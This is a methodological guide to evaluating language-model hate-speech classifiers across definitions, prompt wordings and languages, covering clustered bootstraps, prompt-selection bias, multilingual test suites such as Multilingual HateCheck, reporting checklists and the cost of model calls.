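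The size of the problem depends on how strongly the changes within a template are correlated. With seven sentences per template and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4 times what it would be for independent sentences. The 2,275 sentences carry about as much information as 569 independent ones, and the true standard error is twice the one calculated by assuming independence.

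A bootstrap that draws whole templates accounts for this. The researcher draws 325 templates at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all seven sentences of each with their labels from every prompt. The researcher then calculates the definition's effect on this new set and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Wang and Song resampled templates this way for their excess errors. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library with a function for such clustered data, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives formulas for the same purpose.

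Batching creates clusters too. Mamaev and colleagues sent Claude up to 50 texts in one prompt, and in their fake news test it often gave the whole batch the same label. When they resubmitted one batch, all 50 labels changed. They concluded that the effective sample was 12 batches rather than 600 texts. Resampling the batches gave an interval of 6% to 39% for the effect of a paraphrase.

The template bootstrap treats the wording as fixed and covers only the uncertainty about the texts, so a narrow interval from a single wording can still be misleading.

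### Conclusions that depend on the chosen prompt

Researchers can choose among many combinations of model, wording and task design. To measure how these choices affect conclusions, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, redid 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

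Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect, so a researcher who wanted a false positive could almost always get one by choosing the right combination.

The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of an honest mistake. How close a result was to the significance threshold mattered most. This does not contradict the 94.4%, because even when a factor has little effect on average, one of dozens of combinations can still give the desired answer.

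In a test of definitions, a researcher who uses five wordings and two task designs has ten estimates of the effect of removing a group from the list, and could publish only the largest. Choosing the wordings in advance and reporting all ten estimates prevents this.

Taking a majority vote across the prompts also reduces the dependence on any one of them. In Liu's test, voting over ten prompts cut the standard deviation by about 90% compared with single prompts and raised accuracy by about 9%. For hate speech, the vote should be among paraphrases of one definition, and the individual labels should be kept so that readers can see how often the wordings disagreed. Voting makes the labels more stable, but if every paraphrase leads the model back to its default concept of hate speech, the majority label will reflect that concept too.

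## Testing the same definition in several languages

Translating a definition changes its wording more than any paraphrase does, and testing in another language usually requires new texts too. If a definition works well in English but badly in German, the difference has four possible causes.

| What changes | Example | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| The texts | German posts use other insults and refer to other events | Translate the same texts |
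| The language of the instruction | The prompt asks its question in German | Keep the English prompt |
| The translation of the group list | The German word "Geschlecht" can mean sex or gender, so the list may become wider | Check the translated list item by item |
| The groups that matter locally | Caste is important in India but rarely comes up in German posts | Compare only groups that occur in both sets of texts |

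### The groups in each test suite

*Multilingual HateCheck* contains 36,582 test cases in ten languages. It uses the same definition of hate speech for every language, with protected groups based on age, disability, gender identity, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. A native speaker with experience of hate speech research wrote the cases for each language. These writers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, so the cases are not parallel across languages.

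Every language has seven groups. Women, trans people and gay people are among them in all ten, but the others vary.

| Language | Other groups |
|---|---|
| Dutch, Italian | Black people, disabled people, Muslims, immigrants |
| French | Black people, disabled people, Muslims, refugees |
| Mandarin | Black people, disabled people, Muslims, foreigners |
| German | Black people, disabled people, Jews, refugees |
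| Polish | Asian people, disabled people, Jews, immigrants |
| Portuguese, Spanish | Black people, disabled people, Jews, indigenous people |
| Hindi | Black people, Muslims, lower-caste people, North-East Indians |
| Arabic | Black people, Jews and immigrants, among others |

The paper on the suite compares results for French, Italian and Mandarin as if these languages had the same seven groups. But the group it calls "immigrants" is refugees in French and foreigners in Mandarin. A list with "national origin" clearly covers foreigners, but whether it covers refugees is as unclear as whether it covers immigrants.

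The Hindi cases also give attacks on lower-caste people the reference label "hateful", although the definition does not mention caste. A model that applies the list strictly would get these cases wrong, as Hy4 did with some of the English sentences about immigrants. Some group names match the English categories only roughly. The German "Schwule" and the Polish "geje" refer to gay men, and the Hindi cases for trans people use the name of the hijras, a South Asian community that only partly overlaps with the English category.

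Results for a group in one language are a poor guide to results for the same group in another. Of the seven groups tested, a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets did worst on text about gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and black people in Mandarin.

The reference labels are also less certain in some languages. Three annotators checked each case, and at least two rejected the intended label for 0.7% of the Italian cases and 21% of the French ones. The language experts attributed most of these disagreements to annotators not following the guidelines. The suite keeps the disputed cases but marks them in the data, so researchers can repeat the analysis without them.

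*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), a newer test suite for Southeast Asia, is closer to parallel across languages. Translators worked from language-model drafts to turn the same 655 English templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. But they changed phrases that sounded unnatural, and local experts used national legislation to help choose the protected groups for each country. All four lists include religion, ethnicity, and gender or sexual orientation, and all but Indonesia's include disability. Only the lists for Thailand and Vietnam include age, only those for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV, and only Thailand's includes vulnerable workers.

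Native speakers checked 16,415 of the cases, with three people checking each one. Ng and colleagues kept the 13,579 for which all three chose the intended label and found no quality problems. This may have removed different templates in different languages, so a comparison between languages should use only the templates that remain in all of them. The suite also has 19,802 cases written by a language model, which are less suitable for such a comparison because people checked only 400 of them and the model wrote them separately for each language.

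### The best prompt for each language

In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tested four open models on tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, German, French, Italian, Turkish, Hindi and Arabic. They also used *Multilingual HateCheck*, which covers all of these languages except Turkish. They tried 14 zero-shot prompts, including one that asked a plain question, one that gave a definition, one that asked the model to reason step by step and one that told it to act as a moderator. All the prompts were in English, so the study did not vary the language of the instruction.

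The table shows the best zero-shot prompt on *Multilingual HateCheck* for the two strongest models, with its macro-F1 out of 100.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Plain question, 86.4 | Plain question, 84.4 |
| French | Plain question, 84.6 | Plain question, 82.1 |
| Portuguese | Classification instruction, 83.4 | Step by step, 82.2 |
| German | Consider the context, 83.3 | Consider the context, 82.6 |
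| Italian | Moderator role, 78.5 | Identify the target, 78.4 |
| Hindi | Classification instruction, 65.3 | Definition, 65.4 |
| Arabic | Consider the context, 64.0 | Plain question, 70.4 |

Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that each language often needs its own prompt. That may be true, but the best scores are probably a little too high, because they seem to have picked the best prompts on the same texts they report scores for. They set aside validation texts for the classifiers they fine-tuned but describe none for choosing prompts. Suppose 14 prompts are equally good and their measured scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about 1.7 points above the true value on average. Choosing the prompt on one half of the texts and scoring it on the other half removes this bias.

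Comparing each language's best score also mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the prompt. With the best prompt for each language, Qwen scores 2 points higher in Spanish than in Portuguese. Its lead in Spanish is 28 points with the plain question, but with the step-by-step prompt it scores 27 points higher in Portuguese.

### One definition in Spanish and Portuguese

Ghorbanpour and colleagues report the results of every prompt for Spanish and Portuguese, so readers can compare the effect of one definition in two languages. The definition describes hate speech as discrimination, hostility or violence based on race, religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The table shows macro-F1 on *Multilingual HateCheck* with the plain question and with the definition.

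| Model | Spanish: plain | Spanish: definition | Change | Portuguese: plain | Portuguese: definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 86.4 | 82.8 | −3.6 | 82.7 | 79.3 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 84.4 | 80.5 | −3.9 | 56.3 | 79.5 | +23.3 |
| Aya-101 | 67.3 | 58.7 | −8.6 | 64.9 | 55.4 | −9.6 |
| BloomZ | 36.3 | 64.9 | +28.6 | 43.0 | 66.0 | +23.1 |

For three of the models, the definition had a similar effect in Portuguese and Spanish. For Qwen, the effects differ by 27 points, probably because of an error. Each score is the average of three runs, and Qwen's 56.25 for the plain question in Portuguese is almost exactly two-thirds of 84.4. Two runs scoring about 84 and a third with no usable answers would give this average. Llama's Portuguese results show the same pattern. With one, three and five examples of each class in the prompt, it scored 85.8, 86.6 and 57.5, and 57.5 is two-thirds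 of 86.2. If one run did fail, the definition lowered Qwen's score by about 5 points in Portuguese and 4 in Spanish.

Spanish and Portuguese are easy to compare because the languages are closely related and the two suites cover the same seven groups. The definition may have had different effects in Hindi or Arabic. It may also have affected groups differently within each language. For example, it does not mention gender identity, although both suites include trans people. The paper gives no results by group.

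The tweets are less useful for this comparison because each dataset has its own definition. The Italian one counts only attacks on immigrants, Muslims and Roma as hate speech. The Spanish one covers immigrants and women, and the Portuguese one has an open list that includes physical appearance. A prompt that lists women as a protected group should therefore produce apparent errors on the Italian tweets even if the model understands Italian perfectly. Label quality also differs, with a Cohen's kappa between annotators of 0.89 for the Spanish tweets and 0.17 for the Portuguese ones.

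### Defining non-hate as well

*Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (Prome, Tamiti and Barua, 2025) added definitions to a prompt in stages and tested it on 500 texts each from Bengali, English, German and Hindi datasets. The table shows weighted F1 out of 100, with each class weighted by its number of texts.

| Prompt | Bengali | English | German | Hindi | Mean |
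|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 33.9 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Definition of hate speech | 34.6 | 34.0 | 39.2 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| Definitions of hate speech and non-hate speech | 39.6 | 52.6 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| The same definitions in reverse order | 43.7 | 51.3 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 46.5 |

A definition of hate speech alone raised the mean score by only 1 point. Adding a definition of non-hate speech raised it by a further 7.4 points, which Prome and colleagues report as an average gain of 7%. Most of that gain came from English, where the score rose by 18.6 points. In German it rose by 0.8 points, and reversing the order of the definitions added another 6.1.

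Prome and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model that understood languages other than English poorly, so they first translated the non-English texts into English with Google's translation service. The columns therefore differ in their datasets and translation quality, and comparing them reveals little about how a definition works in each language.

When the prompt had no definition, the model also refused to answer most of the time. On a balanced dataset such as the English one, a program that gives every text the same label gets a weighted F1 of 33, close to the scores in the first row. The definitions may have helped mainly by getting the model to answer. Prome and colleagues also describe the model as fine-tuned for hate speech, in which case the test was not strictly zero-shot.

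### Definitions from Levantine countries

Korre and colleagues compared definitions of hate speech for Levantine Arabic, which is spoken in Syria, Jordan, Israel and other countries. They included Nockleby's American definition because the creators of a dataset of Levantine tweets had borrowed it. Llama-3's F1 was 0.32 with Nockleby's definition, 0.67 with Jordanian law, and 0.74 with Israeli and Syrian law.

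The model almost certainly produced these scores by labelling the 500 English posts from Gab, not Arabic tweets, so they probably don't show that local laws work better for Levantine Arabic. Korre and colleagues describe no other test texts, and the figures fit the Gab sample. The counts of matching labels suggest that the model flagged about 55 texts with Nockleby's definition. If 49 of them were among the 250 hateful posts, F1 would be 2 × 49/(55 + 250) = 0.32, as reported. *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech* (Korre, 2025) repeats the results, also without mentioning any Arabic texts.

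The experiment changed only the definition, which was always in English. The scores measure how closely the model's labels matched those of the Gab annotators. The definition from Syria's law may have scored well for reasons unrelated to Syria.

Korre and colleagues count race as the only characteristic in the Syrian law, but the law also punishes stirring up "sectarian" strife and conflict between sects, which could cover attacks on religious groups. The model's nearly identical labels under the Syrian and Israeli laws are therefore weaker evidence that the group lists didn't affect its labels.

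A proper test would need Levantine texts with labels derived from each definition, but suitable texts are hard to find. Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues, in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, point to a shortage of diverse public datasets and to dialectal bias in the existing ones. *Multilingual HateCheck* is not a direct substitute, because its Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic.

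### Naming a country in the prompt

A prompt in another language may also mention a country, for example to make the model consider local norms. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2025) tested such a cue on five open models. They told each model to "adopt the identity of someone from" a named country and then classify a post. The prompt did not define hate speech. They also translated the 4,826 English posts into the countries' official languages. The table shows false-negative rates.

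| Model | English posts, no country | English posts, country named | Translated posts, no country | Translated posts, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 71.4% | 32.2% | 71.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0% | 30.7% | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.1% | 75.1% | 56.3% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 42.4% | 31.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 8.4% |

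When the prompt named no country, translating the posts changed the false-negative rate by at most about 2 points. Having the model adopt an identity more than doubled the rate for Llama and raised it substantially for Mistral Nemo and Gemma. For the other two models, adopting an identity lowered the rate on the English posts but changed it by less than 1 point on the translated ones.

The country may be only part of the cause, because the instruction to play a role may itself have made Llama flag fewer posts. Llama's rate rose to 54% even for the United Kingdom and to 60% for the United States. A prompt that asked for an identity without naming a country would have tested this. The rates are also hard to compare between countries because they cover different numbers of hateful posts. The British rate comes from only 50. The highest rate, 92% for North Korea, covers about 560, compared with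 about 1,300 without a country, probably because Piot and colleagues removed invalid answers.

A general reference to culture doesn't seem to help either. Ghorbanpour and colleagues combined their definition with an instruction to consider the idioms and norms of people who speak the language. On *Multilingual HateCheck*, all four models scored lower with this instruction in both Spanish and Portuguese, although one of the eight drops may be due to another failed run.

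The text of a legal definition can reveal which country it comes from. For example, the Syrian article that Korre and colleagues put in the prompt sets a fine in Syrian pounds. Someone comparing national laws should remove the penalties and other details that do not affect the definition. They could also run the same definition under another country's name to see whether the name alone changes the labels.

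### Comparing the effect by language and group

To find out whether a group list works differently in another language, the researcher needs the listing effect (the percentage flagged when the group is listed, minus the percentage flagged when it is left out) in both languages. The difference between the two listing effects is the interaction between language and definition. For language L and group g,

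interaction = (listed<sub>Lg</sub> − left out<sub>Lg</sub>) − (listed<sub>English,g</sub> − left out<sub>English,g</sub>)

The same formula works for a whole definition if "listed" becomes "with the definition" and "left out" becomes "without the definition". Here are invented results for a closed list in English and German.

| Group | Language | Flagged when listed | Flagged when left out | Listing effect |
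|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | English | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| Immigrants | German | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Women | English | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Women | German | 88% | 58% | 30 points |

For immigrants, the interaction is 20 − 40 = −20 points, so removing the group from the list has less effect in German. For women, it is 30 − 10 = +20 points. The average over both groups is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the list has the same effect in both languages.

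If the percentage of texts flagged is 5 points lower in German with both lists, the interaction, which is the difference between the languages in the effect of listing a group, does not change. But the texts still need to be comparable across languages, because a model changes its label more easily for a mildly hostile sentence than for a threat. The effect of listing a group also cannot exceed the percentage flagged when the group is listed. If the model flagged only 30% of the German hate against immigrants when they were listed, the effect could be at most 30 points, however well the model followed the list. The four percentages, one for each language and list, therefore need to appear alongside the interaction.

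An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect. Suppose there are 325 sentences about immigrants in each language, and leaving the group out of the list only changes labels from hateful to non-hateful. The standard error of the listing effect is then about 2.7 points in English and 2.2 in German. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the interaction is √(2.7² + 2.2²) = 3.5 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −27 to −13. With parallel templates, a bootstrap should draw each template together with its translation, because a sentence that is easy in one language is often easy in the other.

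The interaction is the difference between the listing effects in two languages. If the two effects are estimated equally precisely, the variance of their difference is twice that of either one. Detecting an interaction half as large as the listing effect, with the same confidence, therefore takes about eight times as many texts in each language.

### Crossing the language of the texts and the instruction

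The invented German results above come from German texts with a German prompt, so they cannot show whether the text language or the prompt language reduced the effect for immigrants. A crossed design tests every combination of text language and prompt language. The table gives invented listing effects for immigrants.

| | English instruction | German instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English texts | 40 points | 32 points |
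| German texts | 30 points | 20 points |

Changing only the texts to German lowers the effect by 10 points, and changing only the instruction lowers it by 8. Changing both lowers it by 20, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate drops. In this example, keeping the instruction in English for German texts would avoid half of the loss.

The German instruction includes a translated group list, so the 8-point loss could come from the translation or from the model following German instructions less well. To find out which, the researcher can have two people translate the list independently, then test both versions. If the listing effect is 32 points with one version and 40 with the other, the wording probably caused the loss.

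Back-translation can catch some mistakes beforehand. One person translates the list into German, another who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researcher compares the result with the original item by item. Automatic similarity scores aren't enough for this comparison. When Korre machine-translated 1,000 English hate posts into Greek and Italian and back, the average similarity in meaning was 0.96 out of 1 for both languages, but the translations contained clear errors. In one post, "looking", meaning appearance, became "looking for" in Italian, and the back-translated version still scored 0.97.

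A translated list can cover different groups from the original even when the back-translation is perfect. "Sex" might become "Geschlecht" and then "sex" again, although a German reader could take "Geschlecht" to include gender identity. Two native speakers should therefore apply the translated list to the groups in the test and check that it covers the same ones as the original. If they disagree about trans people, for example, the list needs another word or an explicit decision about that group.

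Testing three groups requires five prompts for each of the four combinations: one without a definition, one with the full list, and three that each leave out a different group. That makes 20 passes through the texts for a single wording of the definition. Paraphrases multiply that number, so it makes sense to start with one additional language.

The groups in this comparison must occur in both languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* covers women, trans people and gay people in all ten of its languages, but its cases would first need matching translations. Groups that matter mainly in one place need a separate analysis. For example, a researcher can run a Hindi test with and without caste on the list and measure how the labels change for sentences about lower-caste people. Testing whether this effect differs in English requires English versions of the same sentences. If the effect is weaker in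 one language, the model may already be more likely to count attacks on lower-caste people as hate speech in that language, so the researcher also needs labels from both languages without a definition in the prompt.

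## What a benchmark report should contain

A test that varies the definition, its wording and the language produces dozens of error rates. To interpret them, a reader needs to know what the prompt contained, which groups it covered and how the researcher chose the reference labels. General checklists for research with language models now cover some of this, but they leave out most details specific to testing a definition.

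### Two checklists from 2026

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents *GUIDE-LLM*, a list of 14 items. A panel of 80 researchers voted on the items and kept only those that received more than two-thirds of the votes. The list includes the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the treatment of malformed answers. Differences between groups or languages and computing costs did not reach the threshold and became optional items.

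The report that sets out AAPOR's four evaluation criteria also describes two levels of disclosure. The minimum level covers the model's task, any human oversight and the number of human respondents, though AAPOR's members had not yet voted on it in May 2026. The higher level, which AAPOR wants journals to require, covers the prompt, model version, dates and settings. A researcher could therefore meet the minimum without publishing the definition of hate speech used in the prompt.

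*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe human annotation. It found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting after the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist in 2022. Only 34% of the papers released their annotation guidelines, which may be the only full statement of the definition behind a benchmark's reference labels.

### The reporting list

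The table lists the items in the order a reader needs them. The last two columns show where each item appears in the two checklists.

| Item | What it lets a reader detect | GUIDE-LLM | AAPOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt in every language | Other instructions mixed in with the definition; a translated list that covers more or fewer groups | Core | Higher level |
| Source and exact wording of the definition | A definition that differs from the one the annotators used | No | No |
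| Groups in the prompt against groups in the texts | Characteristics that the test never checks | No | No |
| Rule for unlisted groups | "Errors" that are really disagreements about scope | No | No |
| Model version and dates of use | A change of model between two tests | Core | Higher level |
| Settings and task design | Effects of temperature, batching or question order | Core | Higher level |
| Refusals and invalid answers | Labels that changed only because the model refused | Core | No |
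| Error rates by group and language, with intervals | A weakness that an average hides | Optional | Only as "known biases" |
| Flip rates with their direction | Changes that cancel out in the total | No | No |
| Spread across paraphrases | An effect of wording mistaken for an effect of content | No | No |
| Score of a prompt fixed in advance, beside any tuned prompt | Gains that come from tuning | Prompt refinements only | No |

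AAPOR does recommend testing different wordings and checking subgroups, but does not list the results as separate disclosures.

The comparison of groups is easiest to read as a small table. Suppose a researcher tests the closed list "race, religion, sex, national origin, age; no others" on HateCheck and on the German part of *Multilingual HateCheck*. Part of the table might look like this:

| Group in the texts | Language | Matching item in the prompt | Label for hostile sentences |
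|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Both | Sex | Hateful |
| Muslims | English | Religion | Hateful |
| Jews | German | Religion | Hateful |
| Immigrants | English | None | Non-hateful |
| Refugees | German | None | Non-hateful |
| No texts | – | Age | Untested |

The table shows that the results for religion come from different groups in the two languages, and that the test does not cover age. It also records the researcher's decision not to count immigrants or refugees under national origin. The report should date that decision, because a researcher who makes it after seeing the labels can pick the interpretation that scores better.

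Model names are often too vague to identify what a researcher tested. Wang and Song give their full prompts, the temperature and the dates of their test, 24 and 25 September 2026. But they call one model "deepseek-flash", with no version number, and they left each model's reasoning setting at its default. If the provider later uses that name for a new model, someone who repeats the test may get different labels, with only the dates to explain why. A report should also say when a setting is unavailable. Feuerriegel and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

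The report should give the number of refusals for each prompt, language and group, and explain how the researcher counted them. A single total could hide that most refusals were for German sentences, or for sentences about one group.

### Reporting the results

Error rates are more useful than a single score because a reader can use them to correct a prevalence estimate. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that labelling errors can bias a later analysis even when accuracy looks high. If p is the true share of hate speech, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the classifier flags a share

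q = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The invented classifier in the first section flagged 17% of the texts, with a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 10%, which is the true share of hate speech in the collection. The formula works only if the classifier has the same error rates on the collection as on the benchmark, which is unlikely when the benchmark consists of written test cases, as HateCheck does.

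Averages over languages can be especially misleading. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and recommend reporting results separately for each language by default. One of their examples is WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, which had an F1 of 79 (out of 100) on Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore, and 2 on Tamil, so the average of about 41 is far from both scores. They also found that seven of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed did not assess false positives.

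The report should also give annotator agreement for each language. In the HASOC shared tasks, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with few digital resources, than in English (0.85 versus 0.81). The Bodo annotators agreed with each other more (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 versus 0.37 for English), so more consistent labels may explain the higher score.

AAPOR advises researchers to choose their measures and acceptable thresholds before they start using a model. They should also choose the main prompt before that point. If they also tune a prompt, the report should state how many prompts they tried and which texts they used to choose among them. A tuned prompt that lists different protected groups changes the definition of hate speech, so it needs its own reference labels.

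### An example with two languages

Suppose a researcher tests two closed lists of protected characteristics. List A contains religion, sex and immigration status, and list B only religion and sex. Each language has 200 hostile and 100 harmless templates, each filled in turn with three groups. The reference labels follow the list, so hostile sentences about immigrants are labelled hateful under list A and non-hateful under list B.

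The table gives invented results for the hostile sentences under a wording fixed in advance. The error rates have 95% intervals in brackets. The next two columns show how many labels changed when list B replaced list A, and the last column gives the lowest and highest error rates across five wordings.

| Language | Group | Error, list A | Error, list B | Changed to non-hateful | Changed to hateful | Range, list B |
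|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Immigrants | 5% (3–9) | 30% (24–37) | 132 | 2 | 24–41% |
| English | Women | 10% (7–15) | 10% (7–15) | 4 | 4 | 8–12% |
| English | Muslims | 4% (2–8) | 5% (3–9) | 4 | 2 | 4–7% |
| German | Immigrants | 8% (5–13) | 80% (74–85) | 30 | 6 | 71–86% |
| German | Women | 25% (20–31) | 25% (20–31) | 12 | 12 | 14–36% |
| German | Muslims | 5% (3–9) | 6% (3–10) | 5 | 3 | 4–9% |

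With either list, the model also flags two of the 100 harmless sentences about each group.

In English, the macro-F1 is 0.95 with list A and 0.89 with list B. In German, it is 0.90 with list A and 0.75 with list B. Someone who saw only the average, 0.87, might well accept the classifier for both languages.

In the table, removing immigration status from the list of protected groups lowers the share of hostile sentences about immigrants that the model flags by 65 percentage points in English, but by only 12 in German. None of the five wordings solves this problem. In German, the model also misses a quarter of the hate against women. Swapping the German results for women and Muslims would not change any F1 score.

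The error rate for German sentences about women is 25% with both lists of protected groups. Switching lists changed 24 labels, but the rate stayed the same because 12 became wrong and 12 became right. The rate ranges from 14% to 36% depending on the prompt's wording, which is a wider range than its confidence interval.

### Wang and Song's recommendations

Wang and Song make four recommendations for measuring concepts such as hate speech with a language model. They tested only English, so each recommendation needs some thought before a researcher applies it to several languages.

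The recommended measure, excess error on shared templates, works within any language that has the same templates for every group. It is less suitable for comparing languages because it depends on which other groups are in the test, and these vary by language in *Multilingual HateCheck*. The excess error for women could therefore differ between Hindi and German even if the model missed the same share of hate against women in both. Plain error rates on matched templates avoid this problem.

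Another recommendation is to check whether the model's stated reasons change when only the group name does. For other languages, a researcher would need to find equivalents of Wang and Song's English search phrases in each language or request all reasons in English, which changes the task. Stated reasons are weak evidence of how a model chose its label, so this is the easiest check to justify leaving out.

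Counting the errors that all models share is probably the most useful of the four for multilingual tests. If four models each mislabel 10% of 1,000 German cases independently, the expected number of cases mislabeled by all four is 1,000 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.1. If all four mislabel the same 20, a native speaker should check those cases for a bad translation or a doubtful reference label. The models may also share a real weakness in German. A multilingual report should calculate the expected number within each functional test, as Wang and Song did, and separately for each language.

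Some benchmarks report how often a model labels both texts in a pair correctly, such as a sentence and its translation. Wang and Song recommend comparing this figure with the product of the two separate accuracies, the result expected if errors are independent. For a model with 95% accuracy in English and 90% in German, the product is 85.5%. In their data, the observed figure was always within 0.8 points of the product, so reporting it added little to the separate accuracies.

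The correlation between errors was more informative. It was 0.55 for Hy4 on pairs that were mostly a plain sentence and a misspelled version of it, so the model often missed both. With translations, a high correlation would suggest that the same sentences are difficult in both languages, while a low one would suggest that the problems are specific to each language.

### The number of model calls

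A full version of the example needs 16 prompts: five wordings of each list, five wordings of a neutral text of the same length, and one prompt without a definition. There are 900 texts in each language. The reduced version has three wordings of each list and one prompt without a definition. It uses English instructions for both languages.

| | Full design | Reduced design |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per language | 900 | 900 |
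| Prompts | 16 | 7 |
| Combinations of text and prompt language | 4 | 2 |
| Task designs | 2 | 1 |
| Runs | 3 | 1 |
| Model calls | 345,600 | 12,600 |

These figures are for one model and one text per call. The reduced design should also include two checks, a second run and a second task design, each using one wording of each list. Each check takes 2 × 900 × 2 = 3,600 calls, which brings the total to 19,800, about 6% of the full design. The second task design meets the minimum that Reiter and colleagues recommend for estimating prevalence.

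When money is short, the researcher should keep both lists, several wordings, every group and the harmless sentences. The researcher can cut the neutral text first, because the two lists are almost equally long, and then the repeated runs, which added far less variance than the task design did in the study by Reiter and colleagues. Using only English instructions halves the number of calls but doesn't show how the model would respond to German ones. Halving the number of hostile templates also saves calls, but it widens the margin around an error rate of 25% from about 6 percentage points to 8.5.

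Reiter and colleagues put the cost of 9,000 single-tweet calls at $12.33 for GPT-5.4 and $0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. At those rates, the full design would cost about $470 with GPT-5.4 or $28 with GPT-4o-mini, and the reduced one about $27 or $1.60. Longer prompts, or answers that include reasons, would cost more. Putting six tweets in each call cut the cost by about 76%, but batching changes the labels, so it makes sense only if the deployed classifier will also label tweets in batches.

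Human work can cost more than the model calls. Mustafa and Wu report that one multilingual benchmark paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its texts. At those rates, if each template takes three minutes, adapting the 300 German templates would take 15 hours and cost $285 to $810, not including checks of the translations or paraphrases.
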